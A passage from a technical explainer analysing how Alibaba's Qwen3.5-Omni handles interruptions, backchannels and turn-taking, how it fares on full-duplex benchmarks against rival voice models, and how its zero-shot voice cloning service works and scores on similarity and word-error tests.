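| 800 ms (default) | 1,035 ms | 1,235 ms |
| 900 ms (Python example) | 1,135 ms | 1,335 ms |
| 6,000 ms (maximum) | 6,235 ms | 6,435 ms |

All these figures assume that the model starts preparing its answer only after the silence ends. With eight requests at once, the wait for Plus at the default setting grows to about 1.8 seconds.

Even at the minimum silence setting, both models reply more slowly than the human average, and the system would answer during many ordinary pauses. Alibaba Cloud warns that lower values "may cause false triggers during brief pauses". People can reply so quickly because they predict the end of a sentence. A machine could do the same by answering quickly after a complete question and waiting longer after half of one, but a fixed silence setting makes it wait equally long after both.

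### Cases that meaning alone does not settle

"Semantic validity" is a narrower test than recognising what the user intends. It can separate speech from coughs and perhaps from "uh-huh", but many meaningful sounds still leave it unclear whether the model should stop.

The same word can call for different responses. Suppose the model says, "I can book the seven o'clock table. There is also one at eight, by the window." A "yes" after the first sentence may accept the earlier table, or it may only mean "go on". In a 1984 study of American conversations, Gail Jefferson found that listeners who said "mm hm" tended to keep listening, while those who said "yeah" were often about to speak. The choice of word is therefore some evidence of whether the listener wants to speak, but it isn't conclusive.

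Interpreting the "yes" also depends on which words the user had heard by then. The server may have generated several seconds of speech beyond that point, and Alibaba Cloud's list of messages that a device can send includes none for reporting how much it has played. The idle timeout starts when playback ends, so the server presumably estimates playback from the length of the audio. If the estimate is wrong, the model could match the "yes" to the wrong table, or treat something as already said when the interruption had cut it off.

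"Wait" is harder for a different reason. A parent may say it to a child while the model is talking. The word and its meaning are clear, so a filter that checks only for meaningful speech would stop the answer. Useful clues that the parent is addressing someone else include a name before the word, a voice turned away from the microphone, or a camera image of the parent looking elsewhere. Qwen3.5-Omni can take in images during a live conversation, at a recommended rate of one per second, but Alibaba doesn't say that the semantic mode uses them.

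When a user pauses mid-sentence, the system has to recognize that the turn is unfinished. For example, a user might say "I'd like to fly to", look at a calendar for a second and a half, and then add "Osaka on the ninth." By default, the server closes the turn after 800 ms of silence, so about 1.2 seconds into the pause the model may be asking where the user wants to go. Because it ended the turn too early, the system then has to decide whether "Osaka on the ninth" should interrupt that question. Grammar would help here, because "I'd like to fly to" is incomplete, but it wouldn't help if the user paused after "Osaka", when the sentence could already be complete. Grammar also can't show whether another group of digits is coming when someone reads out a phone number.

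A quiet objection, such as "no, not that one" murmured while the model is speaking, may fail to interrupt it. Alibaba's semantic mode takes the same threshold as the acoustic mode, which suggests that an acoustic detector first picks out the sounds to be judged. If so, a murmur below the threshold is never judged for meaning. Alibaba Cloud advises raising the threshold in noisy places, which makes this failure more likely. A low threshold, like the 0.1 in the Python example, makes more sense in semantic mode, because its filter can reject the extra noise that gets through.

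Backchannels also differ between languages. *The Conversational Use of Reactive Tokens in English, Japanese, and Mandarin* (Clancy, Thompson and colleagues, 1996) found that Mandarin speakers used them much less than English or Japanese speakers. Japanese listeners often placed them in the middle of the other person's sentence, while English and Mandarin speakers more often waited for a point where the sentence could end. A system trained mostly on Mandarin conversations might therefore mistake a Japanese listener's frequent "hai" (also the ordinary word for "yes") for repeated attempts to speak. Alibaba doesn't say in how many languages the semantic mode can recognise a backchannel.

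### What each mistake costs

If an "uh-huh" of 400 ms needlessly stops Plus under the default settings, the user waits at least another 1.2 seconds after making the sound. Playback doesn't resume where it stopped, because the device has discarded the rest of the answer and Alibaba's interface has no resume command. Instead, the model generates a new response to the "uh-huh", which may continue the explanation, restart it or ask what the user meant. A user who makes such sounds every few seconds could struggle to hear a long answer to the end.

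When the system misses a real interruption, the user has to listen to speech they don't want or repeat themselves more loudly. This is irritating in casual conversation, but it matters more when the model can use tools, as Qwen3.5-Omni can, and the user is saying "no, don't send it".

The system can also misjudge when the user has finished speaking. If it answers too early, it cuts the user off and responds to an incomplete request. If it answers too late, the user may wonder whether the connection has failed and start talking again just as the answer begins.

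How readily a system should stop depends on whether missing an interruption is worse than stopping needlessly. If missing one is three times as bad, and *p* is the probability that a sound is a real interruption, then the average harm is 3*p* from ignoring the sound and 1 − *p* from stopping. Stopping is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/4, even though most sounds near that level are not interruptions. During a bedtime story, where a needless stop is worse, the system should stop only on much stronger evidence.

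Alibaba has since given developers some of this choice through a third mode, `semantic_vad_ec`, which its reference for the live service recommends for customer service. This mode lets the user's speech interrupt the model more readily than `semantic_vad` does, but still filters out meaningless noise. It works only with Qwen3.8.

Developers who use Qwen3.5-Omni can avoid both judgements by switching automatic detection off. Alibaba Cloud's *Real-time multimodal interaction flow* recommends this manual mode for push-to-talk applications. The user's device marks the end of each turn, for example when the user releases a button. The device stops sending sound while the model answers, so coughs and echoes can't interrupt it. The user can't interrupt it by saying "wait" either, and has to press something to stop the voice.

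## How well the turn-taking works

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no score for how well the model handles interruptions or backchannels. It includes four tests of spoken dialogue, but in all of them the model receives audio and answers in text, so they don't measure when it starts or stops talking.

One of the four is VoiceBench. Plus scored 93.1 on it and Flash 87.8, compared with 88.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models answer spoken questions and are graded on the content of their answers. The benchmark's nine parts cover question answering, reasoning, following instructions and safety, according to *D2* (2026), a paper on another voice system. Nobody coughs while the model is answering, so a model that stopped talking at every cough could still score 93.1.

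### How researchers measure turn-taking

Many research groups use Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests that began in 2025. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 play short clips of a user's speech to a model and record what it does. The clip counts below come from *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) and *DiffuPlex* (2026), two papers that used the tests.

| Version | Situation | Clips | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
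| 1.0 | The user pauses mid-sentence | 353 | Stay silent |
| 1.0 | The user talks at length | 55 | Give short backchannels without taking the turn |
| 1.0 | The user finishes | 119 | Answer |
| 1.0 | The user interrupts | 200 | Answer the interruption |
| 1.5 | The user interrupts | 200 | Stop and respond |
| 1.5 | The user makes a backchannel | 98 | Carry on |
| 1.5 | The user talks to someone else | 100 | Carry on |
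| 1.5 | Other people talk in the background | 100 | Carry on |

The main score in version 1.0 is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. The rate should be low when the user pauses and high when the user has finished. The backchannel clips in version 1.0 test whether the model murmurs "uh-huh" at suitable moments, by comparing its timing with that of human listeners. In version 1.5 the user makes these sounds instead, which is the case semantic interruption is meant to handle. According to *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), version 1.5 labels the model's behaviour after each overlap, for example as responding to the new speech or resuming the old answer.

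Version 1.0 measures the delay from the end of the user's speech to the model's first word. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the delay counts as zero if the model starts too early. Cutting the user off therefore lowers the average and makes a model look quick. Version 1.5 also measures stop latency, how long the voice continues after the user starts talking over it.

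Version 2 replaces the clips with longer spoken tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-Realtime plays the user. *Instruct-FD* (2026) argues that this makes results harder to reproduce. Version 3 tests whether a model can use tools correctly when users hesitate and correct themselves. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks on the first attempt and spoke over the user in 13.5% of cases. Gemini Live 3.1 completed 54% and never answered in 22 scenarios.

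None of these scores alone is enough to judge a model. A system that stops for every sound will pass all the interruption clips and fail all the backchannel clips, and one that can't hear while it talks will do the reverse.

### Outside tests of Qwen3.5-Omni

At least two research groups have tested the live version of Flash. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexOmni*, compared it with their own model and several rivals on version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench:

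| System | Score | Response delay |
|---|---|---|
| DuplexOmni | 72.6% | 0.51 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36.3% | 0.50 s |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 27.8% | 1.82 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 26.4% | 1.25 s |
| Qwen3-Omni Flash | 25.2% | 1.28 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 24.1% | 2.57 s |

The new Qwen model's score is barely better than the old one's, but the score is hard to interpret because it combines four situations into one percentage, which Huang and colleagues call a takeover rate. If it is the share of all 498 clips in which the model took the turn, a perfect system would score about 40%, since only 200 clips contain an interruption. DuplexOmni's 72.6% would then be a poor result, yet Huang and colleagues present it as the best.

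The score is more likely an average of the success rates for the four situations. *DuplexCascade* (2026) uses this kind of average for version 1.0, because a high takeover rate is good in some situations and bad in others. A system that responded to every sound would succeed in one situation out of four and score 25%. Both Qwen models, Doubao and Gemini are within three points of that. If this reading is right, Qwen3.5-Omni stopped for nearly everything in this test, as a model with ordinary acoustic detection would. Huang and colleagues published in June and used Alibaba's API, where acoustic detection is the default, so they may not have turned on the semantic mode.

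With the default 800 ms of silence, Flash should take about 1.04 seconds to start its answer, which leaves about 0.2 seconds of the 1.25-second delay for the network.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same variant alongside 13 other models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice. Of its 4,691 test cases, 2,531 came from recordings of real conversations, meetings, customer service calls and interviews. The cases cover eight actions, including stopping, carrying on, and recovering after an interruption. For actions that depend on what the tested model is saying, a second AI model follows the answer as it comes and chooses when to play the user's recorded interruption.

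Dong and colleagues score each action twice, first on whether the model takes it and then on whether it follows through. If a user says "wait" and starts to explain why, a model that stops passes the first check, but it fails the second if it starts talking again before the user has finished. The second rate counts only cases that passed the first, so a model that stops 80% of the time and follows through in half of those cases handles 40% of all cases properly. Dong and colleagues found that the 14 models performed unevenly across actions, followed through poorly, and adapted little to different kinds of conversation.

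Neither group tested Plus. Playing the same clips to the same model in acoustic and semantic mode would be the clearest way to measure what semantic interruption adds. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) tested the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, in both kinds of mode. The comparison for Qwen3.5-Omni would require 498 short clips and ordinary API access.

*AdaptDuplex* (2026) found that the older Qwen3-Omni, using plain voice activity detection, took the turn during 99.3% of synthetic pauses in the user's speech and 94.9% of recorded ones. Qwen3.5-Omni's semantic mode may not do much better, because it still ends the user's turn after a fixed length of silence.

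### How rivals handle interruptions

In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the main American services in August and September 2026, but no Alibaba model. They played the same synthetic recordings to every system, with up to 30 items for each situation. In the pause items, 1.5 seconds of silence split a sentence in two, and the model failed if it made any sound in the gap. To test backchannels, they played sounds such as "ok" and "mhm" during the model's answer and checked whether it continued that answer.

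| System | Waits through a pause | Answers on time | Stays on track after a backchannel | Handles an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live (OpenAI) | 77% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (OpenAI) | 87% | 93% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google) | 46% | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Chain of separate models | 0% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

GPT-Realtime lost track of what it was saying after half of the backchannels. He et al. ran it with acoustic detection, so a semantic filter should reduce this fault. With only 28 graded items, though, the true rate could be between about a third and two-thirds. The chain scored perfectly on backchannels because it doesn't listen while it speaks, which is also why it handled fewer than a quarter of the interruptions.

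The comparison between services is also rough because their tests differed. GPT-Live was played a wider range of backchannels than GPT-Realtime. Interruptions came within the first second of GPT-Realtime's and Gemini's answers, but later in GPT-Live's.

A slow connection can improve these scores. He et al. timed each system from the user's end, where GPT-Live's sound arrived about 1.5 seconds late. When they used the server's clock to remove that delay, GPT-Live's overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. By that clock, GPT-Live had started talking in 28 of the 30 pauses. In most of those pauses, the user had resumed speaking before the sound arrived, so the model appeared to have waited.

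The same thing could happen with Qwen3.5-Omni. With default settings and no network delay, Flash would start to answer about 1.0 seconds into a 1.5-second pause and Plus about 1.2 seconds into it, so both would fail. A network delay of 0.3 seconds would push Plus's first word past the end of the pause, and Plus would pass despite misjudging the pause in the same way. Anyone comparing Qwen3.5-Omni with a rival would therefore need to measure the network delay of both.

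### Alibaba's later voice models

Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime on 15 July 2026. According to *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 智东西, a preview version scored 97.8% for conversational fluency in May on Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks AI models. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1%. The Alibaba model's turn-control component uses the sound, the meaning of the words and the speaker's voice characteristics. Developers can also upload a recording of the main user so that the model follows that voice and ignores others.

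Despite its high fluency score, the model often responded to background speech it should have ignored. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), Alibaba's September report on the next version, found that version 3.0 responded to 73% of the background speech clips in Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5, while version 3.1 responded to 13%. The preview may have differed from the released model, but 73% is a poor result for a system whose preview had just led a fluency ranking.

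Version 3.1 uses one model to write the answer and another to decide whether to keep listening, start speaking, stop or resume. Qwen3.5-Omni has no option to resume.

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, the direct successor to Qwen3.5-Omni, also came out in September. Alibaba said the model's average score across 30 evaluations was more than 26% higher than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's, according to TechNode. Alibaba also reported gains in coding, long documents and live interaction, so the average can't show how much better the model handles interruptions.

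On 30 November, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a full-duplex model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), reported that the model took the turn in 99.16% of cases when the user had finished, and continued its answer through 96.94% of user backchannels. A 94.5% response rate to interruptions comes from a weaker source, *阿里发布全双工语音模型，对AI赛道影响有多大？* (2026), an article by the account 智能生活手册 that is labelled as AI-generated. The short release announcement published by the business news outlet 第一财经, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026), has no scores.

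The reported success rates fit the number of clips in Full-Duplex-Bench. The benchmark has 119 clips of finished turns, 98 of backchannels and 200 of interruptions, and the rates correspond to 118, 95 and 189 successes. The 94.5% for interruptions is weak evidence, because any multiple of 0.5% gives a whole number of clips out of 200, but the other two rates would be unlikely to match by chance. The figures are probably real Full-Duplex-Bench results, though they come from Alibaba's own tests.

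These are also some of the model's better results. It averaged 83.65 over ten tests of full-duplex abilities. If the three figures above are among the ten, the other seven average about 78. On version 3 of Full-Duplex-Bench, the model completed 58% of the tasks at the first attempt, close to the 60% that GPT-Realtime had reached in April.

### What two continuous streams change

In Qwen3.5-Omni, an interruption ends one response and leads to another. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live instead keeps two streams on the same timeline. According to 凤凰网, one carries the user's speech and the other tracks whether the model is speaking. The model extends both continuously, so it keeps deciding what to say and whether to say it now.

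If the user says "I don't eat eggs" while Qwen3.5-Omni is reading out a recipe, it has to stop and start again. A model with two streams can listen while it talks, so it can finish the current step and leave the eggs out of the next one.

A mistaken stop also matters less with the new model, which Alibaba designed to correct itself from context after it stops wrongly or speaks too soon. After an "uh-huh", it could pause briefly and then continue the sentence. This eases the conflict between speed and accuracy, because a model that can resume can stop at once and then decide whether to continue. Qwen3.5-Omni can't undo a stop, so it should identify a sound before stopping.

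The successes behind the 96.94% figure may include answers in which the voice broke off briefly and then resumed, since Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5 has a label for answers that resume. A listener would notice those breaks, especially if they came every few seconds.

Other companies have made the same change. OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July. It processes incoming and outgoing sound at the same time and passes harder questions to a second model, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live has a similar arrangement for slow tasks, and the user can add conditions to a task or cancel it while it runs. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full Duplex Speech LLM* reports that the company's full-duplex model, Seeduplex, produces half as many false responses and false interruptions as models that take turns.

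### Real rooms, other languages and users' preferences

All the user speech in Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5 and *InteractionBench* is synthetic, and in *InteractionBench* it also has no background noise or room echo. A real user may mumble, laugh while talking, or use a loudspeaker that sends the model's voice back into the microphone. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from Alibaba, added noise and frequent interruptions to 293 simulated conversations. The three open models it tested often failed to respond to interruptions under these conditions.

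*TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on more realistic material, recordings of people talking to each other. The best system caught 94.5% of interruptions, but with a median delay of 994 ms, long enough for the person interrupting to say several words. *TurnBench* also criticises earlier benchmarks for each using its own definitions of backchannels and interruptions, so the same word can refer to different behaviour in different tests.

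Most of these tests use English. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) added Japanese and found that the systems behaved differently in the two languages. Good results in English would therefore be weak evidence of how Qwen3.5-Omni handles backchannels in Japanese or Swahili.

A higher score may not make a conversation more pleasant either. He and colleagues did not measure how natural the conversations seemed or which system listeners preferred. Some users may like a voice that pauses whenever they murmur because it seems attentive, while others may find the pauses maddening. Someone who speaks slowly might prefer a two-second wait to a fast system that sometimes cuts them off. To find out, researchers would have to let people talk to the same model with different settings, without telling them which was which, and ask which they would rather use again.

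## Voice cloning from a short recording

The Thinker generates the text of every answer that Qwen3.5-Omni speaks, whichever voice the model uses. The model will therefore use a voice cloned from a short recording to say things the speaker never said, sometimes in languages the speaker doesn't know.

### What makes cloning zero-shot

Engineers call voice cloning zero-shot when a model copies a voice without further training. The model takes the recording as input, and its weights don't change. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), which describes a text-to-speech system from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, uses the term more narrowly, for systems that need only the recording. It uses "one-shot" for systems that also need a transcript of the recording. Alibaba makes the transcript optional.

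Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues a model's training on recordings of one speaker, which takes more audio and computing. MiniMax uses it for what it calls professional voice cloning, adjusting only the numbers that represent the speaker. The Qwen team fine-tuned the Talker on particular speakers in the last stage of its training, but the cloning service that Alibaba sells involves no training.

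In voice design, the developer describes a voice in words, such as "a calm older woman with a slight rasp", and the system generates one that fits. The result isn't meant to resemble any real person. Alibaba Cloud's general guide, *Voice cloning*, treats voice design as a separate service. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS family of text-to-speech models has separate models for preset voices, voice design and cloning, according to vLLM's *Qwen3 TTS 12Hz 1.7B CustomVoice*.

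Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice in live speech but keeps their words, timing and intonation, so an actor could use it to play a game character live. Qwen3.5-Omni isn't built for this. A user could ask it to repeat what they say, but at the default settings it would start at least a second after they stopped talking, and it would generate its own intonation.

### How the Talker copies a voice

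A network can copy a new voice without further training because it has already been trained on many others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confucius4-TTS* how this works in a text-to-speech model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. They grouped their training recordings by speaker and picked two by the same person. The model received the first recording as a sample, along with the text of the second, and had to produce the speech in the second. After enough speakers, it had learned to take the voice from the sample and the words from the text. The two recordings have to differ, or the model could just reproduce the sample. The Qwen team hasn't described how it paired its recordings.

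Many voice cloning systems compress the sample into a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that represents the voice. In the first stage of Confucius4-TTS, this list has 1,280 numbers whether the sample lasts three seconds or thirty. An encoder produces it by taking a weighted average over the whole recording. Averaging keeps constant features such as timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices on the same note, but it tends to lose features that change from moment to moment, such as where the speaker pauses or how their pitch rises at the end of a question. However, MiniMax reports that its embedding captures some of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

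The Talker in Qwen3.5-Omni receives a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, this prompt can hold speech tokens from the sample ("codec sequences") as well as a description of the voice in words. At 12.5 frames per second, a 15-second sample becomes about 190 frames in their original order, each with several layers of codes. The Talker can refer back to any of these frames as it speaks, so it has access to how the person spoke at each moment, not only to an average. The longest sample Alibaba accepts, 60 seconds, becomes 750 frames, well within the 64,000 tokens the Talker can handle.

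The description in words could set an age, a mood or a pace, but the Qwen team hasn't published an example. Customers of the cloning service can supply only the recording, its transcript and its language.

Earlier systems also used the recording itself as a prompt. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to VALL-E, which treated the sample as the beginning of a longer recording and continued it with new words. CosyVoice 2 also worked from a recording and its transcript. Qwen3-Omni could already copy voices in the laboratory, since the Qwen team includes it in its cloning tests. For customers, the main change in Qwen3.5-Omni is that they can supply a voice of their own.

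### What the sample carries besides timbre

A prompt made of speech tokens can carry the speaker's rhythm, accent and emotional tone, as well as unwanted sounds such as room echo. To measure the effect of adding the recording, MiniMax tested the same model on the SEED-TTS sentences with the embedding alone and with the embedding plus the recording and its transcript. It scored word errors and speaker similarity, a measure of how alike two voices are.

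| Speech tested | Errors, Chinese | Similarity, Chinese | Errors, English | Similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone from embedding alone | 0.83% | 0.783 | 1.65% | 0.692 |
| Clone from embedding, recording and transcript | 0.99% | 0.799 | 1.90% | 0.738 |
| Real recordings of the same people | 1.25% | 0.750 | 2.14% | 0.730 |

With the recording, the cloned speech was closer to the original voice but contained more errors. Listeners also found the speech more natural without the recording. MiniMax attributes this to the recording biasing the model towards its own intonation, which may not suit the new sentence. For example, a clone made from a slow reading of a legal notice may tell a joke in the same manner.

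Qwen3.5-Omni's prompt probably involves a similar trade-off, although the Qwen team hasn't published a comparison. This fits the recording advice in Alibaba Cloud's *声音复刻API参考*, the Chinese guide to cloning for this model. It recommends a script that resembles the intended use, so a customer service voice should come from customer service dialogue. The speaker may read with the desired emotion, such as warmth or seriousness, but shouldn't overact.

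In conversation, the Talker also adjusts the emotion in its speech based on what the user has said. A cheerful voice sample would therefore conflict with a sad conversation, and the published tests don't show which has more influence.

### Enrolling a voice

Cloning and conversation are separate steps, and the developer completes the first before the second:

1. The developer sends the recording to Alibaba's enrolment service, along with a short name for the voice and the name of the model that will use it.
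2. The service processes the recording and returns an identifier, a line of text that includes the chosen name and the date. Qwen Cloud describes this as instant.
3. When the developer's software opens a live conversation, it sends the identifier in the setting that would otherwise name a preset voice.
4. The model gives its spoken answers in the cloned voice.

These are the requirements for Qwen3.5-Omni in Alibaba Cloud's *Voice cloning HTTP API reference*, the current page:

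| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 20 seconds recommended, 60 seconds at most |
| Speech | At least 3 seconds of continuous, clear speech, with pauses of no more than 2 seconds |
| Background | No music, noise or other voices |
| Format | WAV (16-bit), MP3 or M4A, in mono |
| Sampling rate | At least 24 kHz |
| File size | Under 10 MB |
| Language | 29 languages and 10 Chinese dialects |

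The sampling rate is how many times per second a recording measures the sound. Ordinary telephone calls use 8 kHz, so a recorded call does not meet the requirement. Converting the file to 24 kHz would technically meet it, but would not restore the detail that the telephone line removed.

The 29 languages listed for samples are the same ones the model can speak, but the dialects differ. For instance, the model can speak Cantonese and Southern Min, but neither is listed for samples. Qwen Cloud's guide lists only ten languages, probably because it is older.

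Alibaba recommends recording in a furnished room of no more than 10 square metres, with the air conditioning off and the microphone about 10 cm from the mouth. The script should use full sentences, because short phrases such as "hello" contain too little of the voice. Enrolment fails if the script contains political, pornographic or violent content.

If the developer supplies a transcript, the service compares it with the recording and returns an error when they differ too much. Bad audio or a mismatched transcript can also lead the service to create a degraded voice instead of returning an error. Qwen Cloud lists a field, `fallback_mode`, that shows when this has happened. A developer who ignores this field could deploy a poor copy without knowing why it sounds wrong. One of the possible reasons for the fallback, `no_valid_asr_segments`, refers to automatic speech recognition, so the service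 probably transcribes the sample itself. The Talker may then receive a transcript even when the developer hasn't provided one.

### One voice for one model

Each identifier works with only one model. A voice enrolled for the live version of Plus fails with the live version of Flash and with the version of Plus that answers uploaded files. Alibaba doesn't explain the restriction. It may store each sample in a form that only the chosen model can use.

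A developer who moves to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash has to enrol every voice again, so they should keep the original recordings. Replacing a bad sample also means creating a new voice with a new identifier, because the service can only create, list and delete voices for these models. For the separate Qwen-Audio models, it can replace the recording and keep the identifier.

Qwen3.8 also offers three cloning modes, for ordinary use, dialects and speaking another language. Qwen3.5-Omni has a single mode, which Alibaba Cloud calls "qwen3.5-omni talker system instruct mode". The name matches the system prompt in the technical report, which is the best public sign that paying customers get the mechanism the report describes.

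### Price and limits

The Chinese guide lists a price of 0.01 yuan per voice, with 1,000 free voices in the first 90 days after a customer activates the service. Failed attempts are free. Alibaba Cloud's English version from April lists the price as 0.01 US dollars, about seven times as much. At either price, enrolment is a negligible part of the cost of running a voice assistant. Alibaba charges for the conversation itself by the token.

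An account can hold 1,000 voices. Cloned and designed voices both count toward this limit, according to the general guide. An app that gave each user their own voice would therefore reach the limit at 1,000 users. Alibaba deletes any voice that has not been used for a year.

The customer is responsible for having the right to use the voice.

### How closely the copies match

To measure speaker similarity, researchers use a speaker-verification model, which other software uses to check whether two recordings come from the same person. It converts each recording into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which for lists *a* and *b* is:

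similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

The Qwen team measured similarity on a public test set from MiniMax. According to Wang and colleagues, the set covers 24 languages, with 100 sentences and two speakers for each. The speakers come from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives results for 20 of the languages and compares Plus with MiniMax and ElevenLabs, an American company known for voice cloning.

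| | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 20 languages | 0.785 | 0.763 | 0.653 |
| Languages with the highest similarity | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Languages with the lowest word error rate | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Plus is clearly ahead of ElevenLabs, but its lead over MiniMax is small on average and varies a great deal between languages:

| Language | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | MiniMax | Difference |
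|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.730 | 0.628 | +0.102 |
| English | 0.833 | 0.756 | +0.077 |
| Chinese | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| Czech | 0.802 | 0.796 | +0.006 |
| Thai | 0.788 | 0.800 | −0.012 |
| Portuguese | 0.792 | 0.805 | −0.013 |
| Hindi | 0.797 | 0.818 | −0.021 |
| Korean | 0.747 | 0.776 | −0.029 |
| Turkish | 0.747 | 0.779 | −0.032 |

With only two speakers per language, one unusual voice or noisy sample can change a score by more than the smaller differences in the table. The scores also can't show that Plus clones English speakers better than French ones. French is also MiniMax's lowest-scoring language and ElevenLabs's second lowest, so the two French samples were probably difficult for any system.

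The Qwen team also doesn't list the exact versions of the rival products it used in the cloning test, though it lists exact versions from March 2026 for a separate test of preset voices. MiniMax's error rate in Chinese was 2.25% in the cloning test and 0.79% in the preset voice test. Cloned voices may be harder to get right, but the cloning figures could also come from an older MiniMax model.

### Clarity, and how a clone can beat a real recording

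The Qwen team reports that Plus had the lowest word error rate in 22 of 29 languages, a figure that combines two tests. On the public set, Plus was compared with MiniMax and ElevenLabs and had the lowest rate in 13 of 20 languages. The other nine languages come from an internal set based on FLEURS, a public collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. There Plus was compared only with real recordings, not with rival products, and had fewer errors in all nine.

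Some of those 13 results are close. In English, Plus got 0.63% of words wrong and ElevenLabs 0.76%. If the 100 sentences average 15 words, that is a difference of about two words in the whole test. ElevenLabs got 74% of words wrong in Thai and 73% in Vietnamese, so its model probably doesn't support those languages, and Plus's lead there is mostly due to how badly ElevenLabs did.

These are four of the nine results against real recordings:

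| Language | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 7.9% | 16.2% |
| Danish | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Urdu | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Norwegian | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Plus can have a lower error rate than the human recordings even though it doesn't speak better Hebrew than the people in them. A synthetic voice follows the text closely in clean, even speech, which is easy for a recogniser to transcribe. A person may read "it's" where the text has "it is", or stumble and start again, and each departure from the text counts as an error. Regional accents, cheap microphones and background noise can also make human recordings harder to transcribe.

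The high error rates for Urdu on both sides suggest that the recogniser, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, transcribes the language poorly, in which case even a perfect voice might score badly. A low error rate is good evidence that listeners will understand the words, but it doesn't measure whether the voice sounds human, because a clear robotic voice could also score very well.

### Speaking a language the sample doesn't contain

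Cross-language cloning is harder for systems that need a transcript, because the prompt pairs text and sound in one language and the model must continue in another. CosyVoice 2, which works this way, had an error rate of 48.1% when generating Chinese speech in Japanese speakers' voices.

The Qwen team's cross-language test covers Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean using CV3-Eval, a public benchmark released with CosyVoice 3. Plus beat Qwen3-Omni in 11 of the 12 language combinations, and in those 11 it also beat CosyVoice 2 and CosyVoice 3. The exception was Japanese voices speaking Chinese, where Plus had 3.55% and CosyVoice 3 had 3.05%. The text of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims the best result for Plus in only 10 combinations.

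For Chinese voices speaking Korean, Plus had an error rate of 4.03%, against 14.4% for CosyVoice 3. The Qwen team highlights this 72% reduction, but Qwen3-Omni had already reached 5.13%, so most of the gain predates the new model. CosyVoice 3 had error rates of 5.87% and 7.92% for the other two source languages paired with Korean, so it seems to be particularly weak at making Chinese voices speak Korean.

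Confucius4-TTS, which needs no transcript, averaged 3.73% over the six combinations that end in Chinese or English. Plus averaged 2.69% over the same six, based on the Qwen team's figures. Each group ran its own tests, so small differences in scoring could explain part of the gap.

All these figures measure only errors, so a clear Korean voice could do well even if it sounded nothing like the Chinese speaker. The Qwen team hasn't published similarity scores for cross-language cloning. The test also favours a clone without an accent, because a recogniser is more likely to misunderstand accented speech. But a Chinese speaker who learned Korean as an adult would probably have an accent, and friends might expect to hear it. Wang and colleagues also used their own cross-language recordings to have people rank the systems, because a recogniser can't judge these qualities.

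### The fine-tuned voice

The Qwen team also tested what it calls "custom-voice" speech, which comes from a fine-tuned version of the model rather than a clone of a customer's voice. The rival models in the test used preset voices, such as OpenAI's Alloy. The CustomVoice model in Qwen3-TTS likewise has predefined speakers. The results therefore show how clearly a fixed voice speaks and don't apply to voices that customers clone.

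The team fine-tuned the voice on recordings in one language and then had it speak 29. Plus had the lowest error rate in 10 languages, ElevenLabs in 8, MiniMax in 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio in 2. In Chinese, Plus beat MiniMax by 0.001 percentage points. In Danish, Plus came last, with an error rate of 7.2%, compared with 2.6% for ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs had an error rate of 114.8% in Thai. The rate can exceed 100% because it is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text, and a system that produces nonsense can make more errors than the text has words.

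Plus made fewer errors with cloned voices than with the fine-tuned one in 19 of the 29 languages. In Danish, for example, its error rate was 3.6% with cloned voices. This doesn't show that a short sample is better than fine-tuning, because the cloning samples were probably in the language the model had to speak, while the fine-tuned voice came from recordings in one language and was also tested in 28 others. But it does suggest that developers who need a clear Danish voice may do well to clone a Danish speaker.

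### What a similarity of 0.79 means

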